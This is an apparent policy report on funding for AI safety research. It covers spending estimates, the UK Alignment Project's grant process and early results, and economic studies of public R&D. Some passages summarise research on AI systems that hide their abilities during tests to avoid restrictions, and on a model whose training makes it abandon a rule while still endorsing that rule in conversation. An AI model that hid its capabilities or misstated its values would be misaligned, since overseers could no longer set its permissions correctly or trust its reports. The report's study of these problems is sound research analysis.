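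Government spending is harder to add up. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a database of events in the field up to June 2026, attributes $159 million to Britain's AI Security Institute, $74 million to ARIA, a British research agency, and about $76 million to Canadian, American and Australian bodies. These totals span several years and include only itemised grants. If most of the money came within about three years, these governments spent around $100 million a year. In June 2026 a draft bill in the US Congress proposed another $100 million a year for the federal centre that tests AI models, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*.

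Governments and companies also fund some research together. Britain's £27 million fund for alignment research includes £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

| Spending | Estimate | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy, 2025 | $220–570 million | Narrow safety work (PierreChuzeville) or all listed AI safety funders (Manifund) | Disagreement about what safety is; double counting |
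| Philanthropy, 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Expected giving by listed funders | Partly forecasts and targets |
| Governments | Roughly $100 million a year | Itemised grants of four countries | Incomplete; assumes an even spread over three years |
| Developers | Unknown | Safety staff and the computing power they use | No agreed line between safety and product work |
| AI infrastructure, 2025 | $420 billion | Chips, data centres and power bought by large American technology companies | Includes ordinary cloud services |

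The lack of data on developers' safety spending is a serious gap because they may well spend more than everyone else combined. Multiplying the number of safety staff by the cost per person would give an estimate, but the headcounts are uncertain too. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* says it guessed what fraction of some organisations' staff worked on safety.

Even if developers spend ten times as much on safety as philanthropists expect to give in 2026, which is a generous guess, all safety spending would total about $20 billion, less than 0.1% of American GDP. In 2025, companies spent more than $700 on AI infrastructure for every philanthropic dollar that Manifund counted for safety.

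### Whether the field could use the money

If spending jumped from $2 billion to $310 billion a year, the field would run short of people long before it ran out of worthwhile problems. In PierreChuzeville's model, sales of shares in AI companies make $6.84 billion a year available for safety in 2028, but the field can use only $0.92 billion of that well. Unspent money reaches about $20 billion by the end of 2032, and the field catches up in 2033. PierreChuzeville stresses that this is a scenario, not a forecast. The $0.92 billion limit may be too low, since Coefficient Giving alone expected to commit more than that in 2026, though on a broader definition of safety.

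Funders are already showing some strain. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller grantmaker, had planned to give $14–28 million in its main 2026 round but recommended $63 million. According to Manifund, the head of the organisation that runs the process admitted that it had caused confusion and delays, and that some recommended applications went unfunded. Part of the new money is going into expanding the field's capacity. Kairos, which brings new people into AI safety, raised $50 million for two years and planned to double its staff within six months.

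If funding grows faster than the supply of trained researchers, it mostly raises their salaries, a form of crowding out. Computing power is easier to buy in bulk, but using more of it for safety may slow other work. When safety research delays a new system, customers lose services, and *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) includes that loss in the cost of the research.

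Jones's total could consist of lost output instead of a research budget. The 4% of GDP that Americans "spent" on Covid was mostly output they gave up by staying at home. Similarly, if developers delayed a powerful system's release by a year to test it, the lost income would count as spending on safety, even though no agency would have paid anything. Jones lists slowing down as one possible way to reduce the risk, and Lashkari notes that most proposals for reducing it affect AI development itself. It is easier to imagine a delay costing something like 1% of GDP than grant committees handing out that much.

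### Who should pay

Jones's model has a single representative person who both pays for safety and benefits from it, so it provides no way to divide the cost among companies, taxpayers and foreign countries. If $10 billion a year were the right total and developers already spent $6 billion of it on the right things, the state would need to add only $4 billion, or it could make developers pay that too through liability or a tax. Jones asks whether governments should tax GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research. If companies kept buying as much as before, a 1% tax on infrastructure spending of $420 billion would raise $4.2 billion, more than twice what philanthropists expected to give in 2026.

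How countries would split the cost is just as unsettled, since each may wait for others to pay, as rival developers may. Chevalier points out that a country can give its own citizens a vaccine first, but cannot keep the benefits of preventing extinction for itself. Other countries have left the United States and Europe to pay for nearly all asteroid defence.

Countries also differ in who besides the government can pay for safety work. ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Safety Money Problem* says independent safety work in China has almost no money, partly because the rules on charities make it hard for donors to support independent organisations. In practice, that leaves the Chinese government to fund it. In the United States, private money may soon be plentiful. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that the head of Coefficient Giving expects fortunes made in AI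 to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic has since listed its shares.

Leaving safety research to these donors is risky because their wealth depends on the companies the research is meant to scrutinise, and that wealth could shrink quickly. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked people who know the field how likely the leading AI companies were to lose most of their value within two years. One respondent put the probability at 10% or more. Such a crash would also reduce tax revenue, but a government could still borrow to keep research teams together.

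## Grants for safety research

A grant is the most direct way for a state to pay for safety research that companies don't do. It makes AI safer only if someone picks a useful question, able people apply, reviewers recognise them, the researchers get the models and computing power they need, and developers use the results. The Alignment Project, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched in July 2025, is a good case to follow.

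### The Alignment Project

The fund supports research on alignment and on controlling AI systems that may be misaligned. It began with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. It offered grants of up to £1 million, up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon, and investment from private venture funds. The founding backers included British and Canadian public bodies, philanthropists and the AI developer Anthropic.

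By February 2026 new partners, including OpenAI, had raised the total to £27 million. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60, about one in 13 applications, with an average grant of around £450,000. The funded projects came from eight countries, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology reported.

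This was a lot of money for the field at the time. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* estimated that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, had put only about $12 million into technical alignment and oversight projects the year before, a small part of its spending on AI safety. But in 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million for a single organisation, more than four times the Alignment Project's whole budget.

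### Choosing the question

The fund set researchers two challenges, described in UK AISI's *Our priority research areas*: preventing AI systems from doing dangerous things even when they try to, and designing systems that don't try. UK AISI said that within these challenges it had concentrated on areas that the AI safety community underrates. Several of its advisers are theorists, and two of them, Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praised the fund for seeking provable guarantees.

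A funder could also ask the experts what to fund. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate the ones they knew. For each area, respondents scored their agreement with two statements from 1 to 5:

- Solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or $10 billion of damage.
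- Another $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress.

The survey ranked areas by the product of the two average scores. These are the top four areas and three that scored high on importance but much lower on what $10 million could do:

| Research area | Importance | Progress from $10 million | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
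| Tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Tests for deception, scheming and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 |
| Getting models to reveal what they know | 4.25 | 3.25 | 13.81 |
| Securing the supply chain | 4.57 | 3.00 | 13.71 |
| Controlling access to models | 4.75 | 2.75 | 13.06 |

O'Brien and colleagues recommend spending small sums on tests and monitoring, and starting larger multi-year programmes for security engineering. Of the 53 people who answered, 52 rated at least one area 4 or higher on both questions. This is encouraging, although they were mostly rating their own specialities.

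The exact ranking deserves little weight, because only about a tenth of those invited took part and most of the leading areas got three or four ratings each. If one person had given the top area a 4 for importance instead of a 5, it would have dropped to third place. The $10 million test is also based on what experts expected such a sum to achieve, since nobody spent it.

Traditional machine-learning theory came near the bottom of the survey, whereas the Alignment Project deliberately recruited mathematicians, learning theorists and economists. The two-year limit partly explains the difference, because theory seldom produces results that fast. The survey also had no direct question about how much money an area already had. Developers have their own reasons to test for dangerous abilities, so a public fund might add more by supporting a less promising area that nobody else will fund. AISI's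 choice is defensible on those grounds, but it relies heavily on AISI's judgement about what the field underrates.

The people best placed to advise a funder often stand to gain from their advice. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and governments. The paper acknowledges that several of its recommendations could enlarge Irregular's market. The advice may still be right, but a government that used only such advice would tend to fund what firms already sell.

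### The call and the review

Applicants to the Alignment Project first had to submit a short outline by 10 September 2025. UK AISI's *How to apply* scheduled the first answers for one week later. If AISI kept to this schedule, its staff had to judge more than 100 outlines a day.

Shortlisted applicants then worked with an AISI researcher, called a research sponsor, to improve their proposals. The sponsor did not sit on the panel that assessed the final versions. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that this was to prevent sponsors from favouring projects they had helped to write. Proposals had to pass all five criteria: relevance, feasibility, innovation, practical use and the team's ability to deliver. An idea with a large potential benefit but a low chance of success could easily fail on feasibility.

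The roughly 700 applicants who missed the shortlist received no individual feedback. If each outline had taken one person a week, the rejected ones would have taken about 15 person-years in total. AISI limited this wasted effort by keeping the outlines short and asking for detailed budgets only from shortlisted applicants.

Critics of public grants often say that review is too slow for AI. AISI planned to decide on Alignment Project grants in November 2025 and announced them in February 2026, almost seven months after the project's launch. By contrast, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that Resolution's grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Resolution is a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who was AISI's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began. It wants to work faster than what it calls "academic speed".

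The comparison is not quite fair, because Coefficient Giving was assessing one organisation with a well-known leader, while AISI had to compare hundreds of teams, many of them new to the field. An open call can find people the funder has never heard of. A government can also run a quicker scheme alongside it. AISI's Challenge Fund, which opened in March 2025, offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project, and the timetable in UK AISI's *Grants* implies a decision within about ten weeks.

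### The terms of the award

AISI normally pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they have met agreed milestones. A university can wait for the money, but a small charity with a payroll of £30,000 a month may have to borrow. AISI can agree to make one payment in advance, but does so only in exceptional cases.

Hiring is another problem because universities can take months to recruit a researcher. AISI wanted projects to start within about two weeks of signing the agreement, and it recommended that projects it funded directly last only four to six months. Projects under the wider fund could run for up to 24 months. When applicants asked how they could start so soon, AISI replied that they could build recruitment into their timetables.

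The terms also exclude training for team members, because AISI expects them to have the skills already. This is a drawback in a field short of trained people. The fund can enlarge the field mainly by attracting established researchers from other subjects. Its first grantees include the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT, who study how to design rules and incentives.

Grants of this kind complicate the idea of additionality. Bergemann and Morris would surely have written papers without the money, but perhaps about auctions rather than AI. If the grant moved them to AI, that field gained their work and economics lost some. The grant achieved less if they were already turning to AI. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its money. The Alignment Project's five criteria do not include this test, although applicants did have to explain why they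 needed the funding.

### Models and computing power

Academics often lack access to the most important systems because frontier developers keep the inner workings of their best models secret. The Alignment Project gives grantees credits for cloud computing and for querying commercial models. Grantees can use these to train and run models that anyone can download, and to observe how a frontier model answers, but not to examine the frontier model's inner workings or training. AISI has priority access to top models, but its published list of support for grantees includes only money, computing credits and expert advice.

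Some safety research hardly needs access to frontier models. The first results below include two pieces of mathematics, and the team behind one of them used OpenAI's models only to brainstorm proofs and examples, with access through a programme for academics. Downloadable models have an advantage for experiments because other researchers can repeat the work, but the findings may not hold for the larger models that companies sell. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that governments subsidise researchers' access to frontier models. Money may not be enough, however, if a developer refuses to let outsiders see how it trains its models.

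### Publication and the first results

Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project gets a free, worldwide licence to use it and can pass that right on to others. People outside a project gain little from results that are kept secret, so limits on publication matter. These limits depend on the project and the funder, and AISI warned that venture-backed projects might face extra ones.

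At least two papers by grantees appeared in September 2026, fourteen months after the launch. One of them, *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026), is a theoretical study of how much freedom to give an AI system when nobody knows its abilities or aims. It assumes that a system can hide an ability during a test but can't fake one it lacks.

In their examples, the right action is a number *θ* and the system chooses an action *a*. The human's payoff is −(*a* − *θ*)², so larger errors do disproportionately more harm. The system's payoff is −(*a* − *θ* − *b*)², where *b* is its bias. Suppose an AI purchasing agent should order 100 parts but has a bias of 20. Without restrictions, it will order 120, and the human's payoff will be −400. The human can limit the damage by restricting which orders the system may place.

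A human could test an AI system and set its permissions according to the result. Bergemann and colleagues show that this works perfectly if more capable systems are less biased. The human gives more freedom to systems that score well, so a capable system has no reason to hide its abilities. If more capable systems are more biased, the human would want to restrict high scorers, so capable systems would deliberately score badly. The human can then do no better than to give every system the same permissions.

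AI companies set permissions partly based on test results, so the finding is relevant to current practice. But it comes from a deliberately simple model, and the paper tests no real AI system.

The other paper, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), reports an experiment. Developers can't demonstrate the right behaviour for every situation a model will meet. One proposed remedy is alignment midtraining, in which a model is trained on many documents about how it should behave before it is trained to act as an assistant. The experiment tested this with an invented job, choosing crews for trading voyages, where a model could pick either the most profitable crew or the one that best satisfied a charter of rules.

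The researchers gave a model about 190 million tokens (short pieces of text) describing dispatchers who follow the charter. They then trained it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and profit led to the same choice. When they tested it on cases where the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. But when they replaced 164 of the examples with ones that favoured profit over the charter, the figure fell to 13%.

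In ordinary conversation, the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so a developer that only asked the model about its values might miss the change. Midtraining also generalized only weakly to rules that the later examples did not demonstrate, raising compliance with them from 19% to 53% in the largest model.

These results suggest that midtraining can't make up for even a few bad examples later on. Baines and colleagues caution that their methods may differ from those of frontier companies, and they ask the companies to be more open about what they do. The paper's acknowledgements list both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, so it is hard to say which funder's money made the research possible.

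Research funded partly by public money has also exposed a weakness in debate, a technique Irving helped invent. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human picks the winner. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) analyses how well AI systems can learn from such verdicts. One member of the team has funding from ARIA, the British research agency, and from Coefficient Giving. The paper constructs problems in which a learner makes at most *d* mistakes if the judge is always right. If the judge errs in *k* debates, the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *d × k* for every learner.

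Debate can magnify human error, at least in the worst case, whereas in ordinary learning from labelled examples, *k* wrong labels add only about *k* mistakes, plus some smaller terms. Australia's industry department funded a related paper, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), in collaboration with the country's AI safety institute.

### Whether developers use the results

A grant to a university puts no obligation on any developer. AISI requires a final report on each project's findings, products and impact, and its staff check whether the team achieved the agreed outcomes. A paper or piece of code can pass this check even if no company ever uses it. A better measure would be whether developers had changed a test or a training method a year or two later, but by then most of the grants will have ended.

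The fund's licence removes one obstacle, because developers do not have to pay to use an invention, but they would still have to bear the safety tax. A negative result such as the one on midtraining may be easier to use, since a developer that already relies on the method can check its own models for the same weakness. The companies that help pay for the fund probably also follow its research more closely than they would otherwise, which is a reason to include them, although doing so also has drawbacks.

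### Companies that fund research on their own products

OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft all support the Alignment Project, and grantees may study their models. OpenAI contributed about a fifth of the project's £27 million. It said its money would not influence how the fund selects projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. A separate charity, Renaissance Philanthropy, administers the money.

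AISI's guidance for the first round, however, allowed each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI announced its contribution five months after applications closed, just as AISI was announcing the first awards, so OpenAI had little opportunity to shape that round. Funders could influence future research more subtly, since a researcher who hopes for a second grant might avoid embarrassing a funder even if nobody asks them to.

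Companies can reasonably be asked to help pay for this research because they benefit from it, and a common pool run by a government gives researchers more independence than a contract with one company. Companies already have a pool of their own. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes a fund of more than $10 million that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in 2023. In its latest round, the fund chose 11 grantees from over 100 proposals. The midtraining paper shows that the Alignment Project can support work that criticizes an approach developers find promising. The government could protect that independence by accepting money only from companies that give up any say in scoring or publication.

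Conflicts of interest can also arise outside companies. One of the first grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, who sits on the fund's advisory board. He is among the most cited researchers in AI, and a fund that excluded everyone with such connections would lose much of the field's expertise. AISI says it considers conflicts of interest from the first stage of review onwards. Publishing how it handled each one would make this claim more credible.

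### Other public programmes

ARIA's Safeguarded AI, a larger British programme than the Alignment Project, has £59 million to fund mathematical methods of verifying that AI systems are safe. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists its teams, which include specialists in formal verification, the use of proofs to check that a system meets its specification. AISI's Systemic Safety grants fund research on how hospitals, financial markets and power grids would cope if AI systems failed or interacted badly.

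Canada's contribution to the Alignment Project is small. Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four Canadian projects receive up to C$165,000 a year each. Two of the four went to researchers at one institute in Alberta (Amii, 2026). The government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which takes part in the Alignment Project, in 2024 with a budget of C$50 million over five years.

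In 2023, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, a $20 million programme partly funded by Open Philanthropy. Such programmes depend on the agency's overall budget. For 2026, the White House proposed cutting that budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion, while treating AI as a priority, but Congress rejected most of the cut.

DARPA, the American military's research agency, has funded research on defences against inputs designed to fool AI systems and on mathematical ways to predict when a system will perform reliably. It mainly wants AI that soldiers can depend on, which overlaps only partly with alignment. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that DARPA lead a new programme on interpretability, control and robustness, but the plan did not itself provide funding.

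The European Union funds AI safety research mostly through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. One recipient is the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a network of universities, institutes and companies that began in 2022.

| Programme | Money | Main aim | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project (UK-led) | £27 million | Alignment and control | 60 projects funded; closed to applications |
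| Systemic Safety grants (UK) | £8.5 million announced in 2024 | Society's resilience to AI failures | 20 projects chosen; closed to applications |
| Safeguarded AI (UK) | £59 million | Mathematical assurance of safety | Funding page marked open in September 2026 |
| Canadian share of the Alignment Project | C$1 million | Alignment and trustworthy AI | Four projects funded in February 2026 |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US) | $20 million | Safety of systems that learn from data | Began in 2023 |

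### No second round in 2026

In February 2026 the British government said that the Alignment Project would open a second round that summer. But by August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said, without giving a reason, that applications were closed and that AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI still expected to offer other academic grants.

A gap like this can waste some of what the first round achieved. AISI had told rejected applicants they could revise their proposals and reapply. A grant of 6 to 24 months also gives an economist or a physicist enough time to learn the subject, but not to build a career in it. Those who can't find more money may return to their old fields just as they become useful. Private donors could take over funding some projects, especially now that Coefficient Giving is making larger and faster grants, though they may prefer different subjects.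 A government could reduce the problem by announcing several rounds at once with a fixed minimum budget.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

Some safety research helps developers build stronger systems, as training on human feedback did. The physicist Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, both at Stanford, have an Alignment Project grant to study a new method of training AI. It is hard to predict which of many possible solutions a model will reach with today's training methods. The new method follows a known probability distribution, which could make the outcome easier to predict and steer. The project will also examine whether a technical change can speed up training and improve performance. If it can, public money will have funded a faster way to build AI.

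The top-ranked area in the 2025 survey has the same problem. One respondent worried that research on predicting new abilities would help people create them, and that this could cancel out the safety benefit.

One answer is that the whole Alignment Project amounts to less than one ten-thousandth of what large American technology companies spent on AI infrastructure in 2025, and those companies are already looking for better training methods. Developers are also more likely to adopt a safety technique if it improves their products. But both points also suggest that the work the grant funds would mostly have happened without it.

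A funder could therefore also ask how much each proposal would help developers who care nothing about safety, and whether one of those developers would pay for the work. The Alignment Project's published criteria include neither question. Applicants would have a reason to understate the commercial value of their work, so AISI's own researchers would need to check the answers.

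## What public research money has achieved in other fields

The Alignment Project's first grants are too recent to show whether public money makes AI safer. Economists have used decades of records from older programmes in medicine, energy and defence to estimate what public money achieved in those fields.

The effect of research funding is hard to measure mainly because funders try to choose the people and fields most likely to succeed. If grant recipients later file twice as many patents as rejected applicants, the money may have helped them, or they may have been likely to file twice as many without it. Comparisons between fields have the same problem, since a government may increase spending on cancer genetics just after a breakthrough, when companies would have filed more patents anyway. A convincing study therefore needs cases in which money went to some people or fields for reasons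 unrelated to their prospects.

### Grants near the cutoff

Luck plays a large part in which applications land just above the funding cutoff. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019), in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, used this to study the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the American government's medical research agency. Committees of scientists rank the applications in their own field. Each institute, such as the National Cancer Institute, then has to fund the applications on its disease in rank order until its budget runs out. An application that one committee ranks fourth therefore beats one that another committee ranks fifth, even if the fifth-ranked one got a better score.

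Suppose two areas of cancer research each have five applications close to the cutoff, each for $2 million, and half of the ten will be funded. If chance decided which, each area could expect $5 million. If the ranking rule instead gives the first area $6 million and the second $4 million, the first has a $1 million windfall. Azoulay and colleagues tested whether areas with windfalls later produced more patents, after allowing for the number of applications near the cutoff and their scores.

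"Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting" examined 153,076 National Institutes of Health (NIH) grants from 1980 to 2005, grouped into 14,085 research areas by disease, scientific field and year. Many patents could be traced back to NIH money through the papers they cited, but companies might have paid for the same research themselves. The study therefore also counted every private patent that drew on similar science, whether or not it cited NIH work. An extra $10 million for an area led to 2.7 more of these patents. If public money had only replaced private research, the increase would have been zero.

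The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from roughly zero to just over five patents. A second method, which follows changes in each area's funding without using the windfalls, gives 3.2 patents and a much narrower range, but it is reliable only if NIH money did not flow to areas as they became more promising. The two methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is more persuasive than either estimate alone.

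About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant for. The results also took a long time to appear. Only about a fifth of the grants awarded in the early 1980s had produced research cited in a patent within ten years.

Howell applied the same idea to individual companies in the US Department of Energy's Small Business Innovation Research programme. Officials rank the applicants in each competition, which has an average of 11 firms and 1.7 awards. They don't know how many awards there will be, so they can't place a favourite just above the cutoff for an award. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell, 2019) compared firms just above and just below the cutoff, using data on more than 4,500 applicants from 1995 to 2013. The figures on venture capital come from an earlier draft, *Financing Constraints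 as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell, 2014).

| Outcome | First grant (up to $150,000) | Second grant (up to $1 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, weighted by later citations | About 250% more | About 100% more, but not reliably once the sample includes earlier winners |
| Chance of raising venture capital | Up from 10% to 19% | No measurable effect |
| Employees | 19% more | No measurable effect |
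| Revenue | 15% more | No measurable effect |
| Average wage | 11% higher | No measurable effect |

The second grant had too few applicants for a comparison at the cutoff, so Howell compared all winners with all losers. This method should overstate the grant's benefits, which makes the weak results more striking. The results were weak partly because of who applied. According to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell's summary of this research, almost 40% of first-round winners did not apply for the second grant, and a disproportionate number of these had raised venture capital. The rules excluded firms that had changed their strategy or were majority-owned by investors.

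A small grant could help a firm by paying for work or by signalling quality to investors. *Financing Innovation* (Howell, 2017) concluded that the signal probably does not explain the effect. Santoleri et al. reached a similar conclusion about a European programme, where firms that received a quality label but no money did not improve. The Energy Department's grants helped young firms short of cash the most. Each award a firm had already won reduced the effect on patents by 20%, and the grants seem to have crowded out private investment among larger firms that won often.

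### Budgets that rise for other reasons

Each of these studies covers one programme, and Clancy cautions in a review of the evidence, *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, that a single programme may not be representative. Broader studies need another source of funding changes that don't depend on whether an industry has promising ideas. Military budgets provide one, since governments raise them in response to wars and threats.

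In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025) used predicted changes in defence research to isolate the effect of public money on private research spending. Their data covered industries in OECD countries, most of them rich, and individual firms in France. The 2019 version of the paper reported that a 10% rise in government-funded research led to a 5–6% rise in privately funded research in the same industry or firm. The think tank ITIF (2019) quoted 4.3% from the same study, so the exact size of the increase is uncertain. Private research also rose in the same industry abroad.

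Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, estimated the effect of American public research as a whole by examining 257 large changes in the research budgets of five federal agencies between 1947 and 2019. They read presidential speeches, congressional reports and newspapers to find out why each change happened, and set aside 46 that responded to the state of the economy, such as stimulus spending in a recession. Most of the others had longer-term aims, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer. The study also allowed for earlier trends in productivity, private research and share prices, in case Congress had been spending more when technology was about to improve anyway.

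After an increase in civilian research budgets, business productivity did not change for several years, but it was clearly higher after 8 to 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens put the return at 140–210%, and a rough calculation gives a similar figure. They estimate that a 1% larger stock of civilian public research raises business output by about 0.06% a year. That stock averaged 3.9% of GDP, so enlarging it by 1% costs 0.039% of GDP. Each dollar added therefore yields about $1.50 (0.06 ÷ 0.039) of extra output a year, a return of about 150%.

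Such a high return would mean the United States has spent far too little on civilian research. But the estimate is based on one country's history, and the space programme accounts for some of the largest budget changes. Excluding NASA's budget leaves the estimated productivity gain about the same size but much less certain.

Defence research brought no lasting productivity gain within 15 years. Fieldhouse and Mertens suggest that secrecy limits its spillovers, and that more of the money goes to developing products than to basic science. They also question how long the effect found by Moretti and colleagues would last. For each dollar added to the stock of defence research, the stock of private research rose by up to 85 cents after about five years, but later fell to as much as 88 cents below its starting level. For civilian research, the rise never exceeded 20 cents.

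### When the money goes into pay

More spending on research does not always produce more research. Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the number of scientists responds little to pay. If a government suddenly spends more, part of the money raises the pay of existing scientists.

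Goolsbee used a national survey of American workers to show that federal research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, especially for physicists, aeronautical engineers and others in defence-related work. He therefore concluded that the usual estimates of research policy's effects may be 30–50% too high. A programme that seemed to increase research by 15% may have increased it by only 10% to 11.5%. Companies without government contracts also had to pay their scientists more, so they could afford less research.

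Goolsbee looked at pay across whole professions, so his result does not depend on which scientists or firms won the money. It is harder to be sure that federal spending caused the rise, because there was no group of physicists outside the labour market to compare with. Pay rose most in defence-related jobs, which makes his explanation more likely.

Studies that compare winners with losers can miss this effect, because a general rise in pay affects both groups. They can even make it look like success. If two start-ups have ten engineers each and one uses a grant to hire an engineer from the other, the winner ends up with 11 and the loser with 9. The grant then seems to have created two jobs, although the total number of engineers has not changed.

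The same problem affects the results on private spending. If public money raises engineers' pay by 5%, a company that keeps the same staff will report a larger research budget. This could explain part of the increase that Moretti and colleagues found, though they also found that the extra private research raised productivity, which higher pay alone would not do.

The shortage should ease slowly as higher pay and more university places attract students. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that increasing civilian budgets enough to raise the government's research stock by 1% led to more new science and engineering doctorates only after seven or eight years. The increase peaked at just over 1% after about ten years.

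### The price of a new topic

A government that wants more research on a neglected problem can try to attract scientists who work on other problems. Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, measured how much money that takes. The NIH sometimes sets aside $2–3 million for a narrow topic, such as brain tumours in children, and invites proposals. Myers used software to compare the keywords in each scientist's earlier papers with those in the invitation. He then inferred how much extra money made up for a less familiar topic from which scientists applied.

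In *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019), Myers estimated that a scientist would need to expect about $4 million in funding to change research direction by 30%, a shift that is common in the data. The NIH's usual grants provide far less. Even a small change in direction can require much more funding. In the paper's appendix, Myers gives the example of a researcher who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys and might next test either a dengue vaccine or a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV, also in monkeys. The HIV-related project is slightly further from the earlier work, and the researcher would want about four times as much expected funding to choose it.

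Familiarity with a topic matters much more than money in scientists' decisions to apply. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), a summary of the study, reports that being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Biologists who change topics may need new equipment costing more than $100,000 per piece, and they lose some of the value of years of specialised training.

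Myers compared scientists whose grant proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic the NIH had asked for. Both effects faded after four to five years. Governments can therefore use grants to steer research, but they may have to keep funding it to sustain the effects.

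Two things make these results less discouraging. The invitations seemed to attract more productive scientists, which may more than make up for the extra cost. NIH staff also told Myers that they use the invitations to fill gaps, so the topics may be ones that scientists particularly dislike. Moving people to a subject they already find exciting could be much cheaper.

Results also depend on how narrowly a funder defines the topic. From 2018 the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition for small firms at the same time. In one, it asked for specific things, such as a replacement for the silver paint on advanced aircraft. In the other, firms could propose anything they thought the Air Force would need. Howell and three colleagues found that winning an open competition made the military more likely to adopt a firm's technology, and also increased patents and venture capital. Winning a narrow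 one had no measurable effect on any of these, according to Howell's NBER summary. The open competitions attracted younger firms with less experience of military contracts, but they also worked better among firms that entered both kinds.

### What carries over to AI safety

Of these results, the one on small grants probably applies best to AI. A new non-profit or a university team that wants to test an idea about deceptive models may be as short of cash as Howell's energy firms, and have fewer ways to raise money. A frontier developer is more like the large firms that win grants repeatedly and seem to use them in place of their own money. Howell's result supports giving many small first grants to outsiders, with later rounds that don't drive away the most successful teams. But a public grant adds little if a donor would have funded the team without it, and donors to AI safety have become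 much richer.

Patents are a poor measure of safety research. Howell and four colleagues followed researchers at 22 American universities whose fields lost federal funding. The researchers became twice as likely to be named as an inventor on a patent, but they published less, especially basic and highly cited work. This was partly because companies had replaced the government as funders and had kept more of the results for themselves. Judged by patents alone, the cut would look like a success. Safety research is most useful when rivals can read it, so a similar shift from public to company money could do harm even if total spending stayed the same.

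Azoulay's method of following citations could still be useful if an evaluator traced which grant-funded papers developers cite when they describe how they tested or trained a model. This would miss research that companies used without saying so. The evaluator should also include results in unexpected areas, since half of the patents linked to NIH funding were in such areas.

The 140–210% return does not carry over to safety research at all, because it measures extra output. The main benefit of safety research is prevented harm, which does not appear in productivity statistics. Gains that take 8 to 15 years to arrive would also come too late if transformative AI arrives sooner. New doctoral programmes are no faster than that, but some safety research is, as the Alignment Project's first papers show.

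Goolsbee's warning applies to AI, though perhaps in a different form. The American government was a dominant buyer of defence physicists' work, so its spending could move their pay, whereas companies set the pay in AI. The Alignment Project's £27 million fund is too small to change that pay, and is more likely to be unable to attract the researchers it needs. If a developer paid safety researchers $1 million a year, matching that for 50 people would cost more in one year than the whole fund. A budget in the tens of billions would be large enough to push up pay across the field.

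The wage problem is smaller when more of the money goes to computing power. Safety experiments can use a lot of it, and even a large public programme would buy too little, compared with the big technology companies, to affect the price much. A project that spent half the usual share of its budget on salaries would lose roughly half as much to higher pay. But none of these studies measured research that depends on access to a few companies' models.

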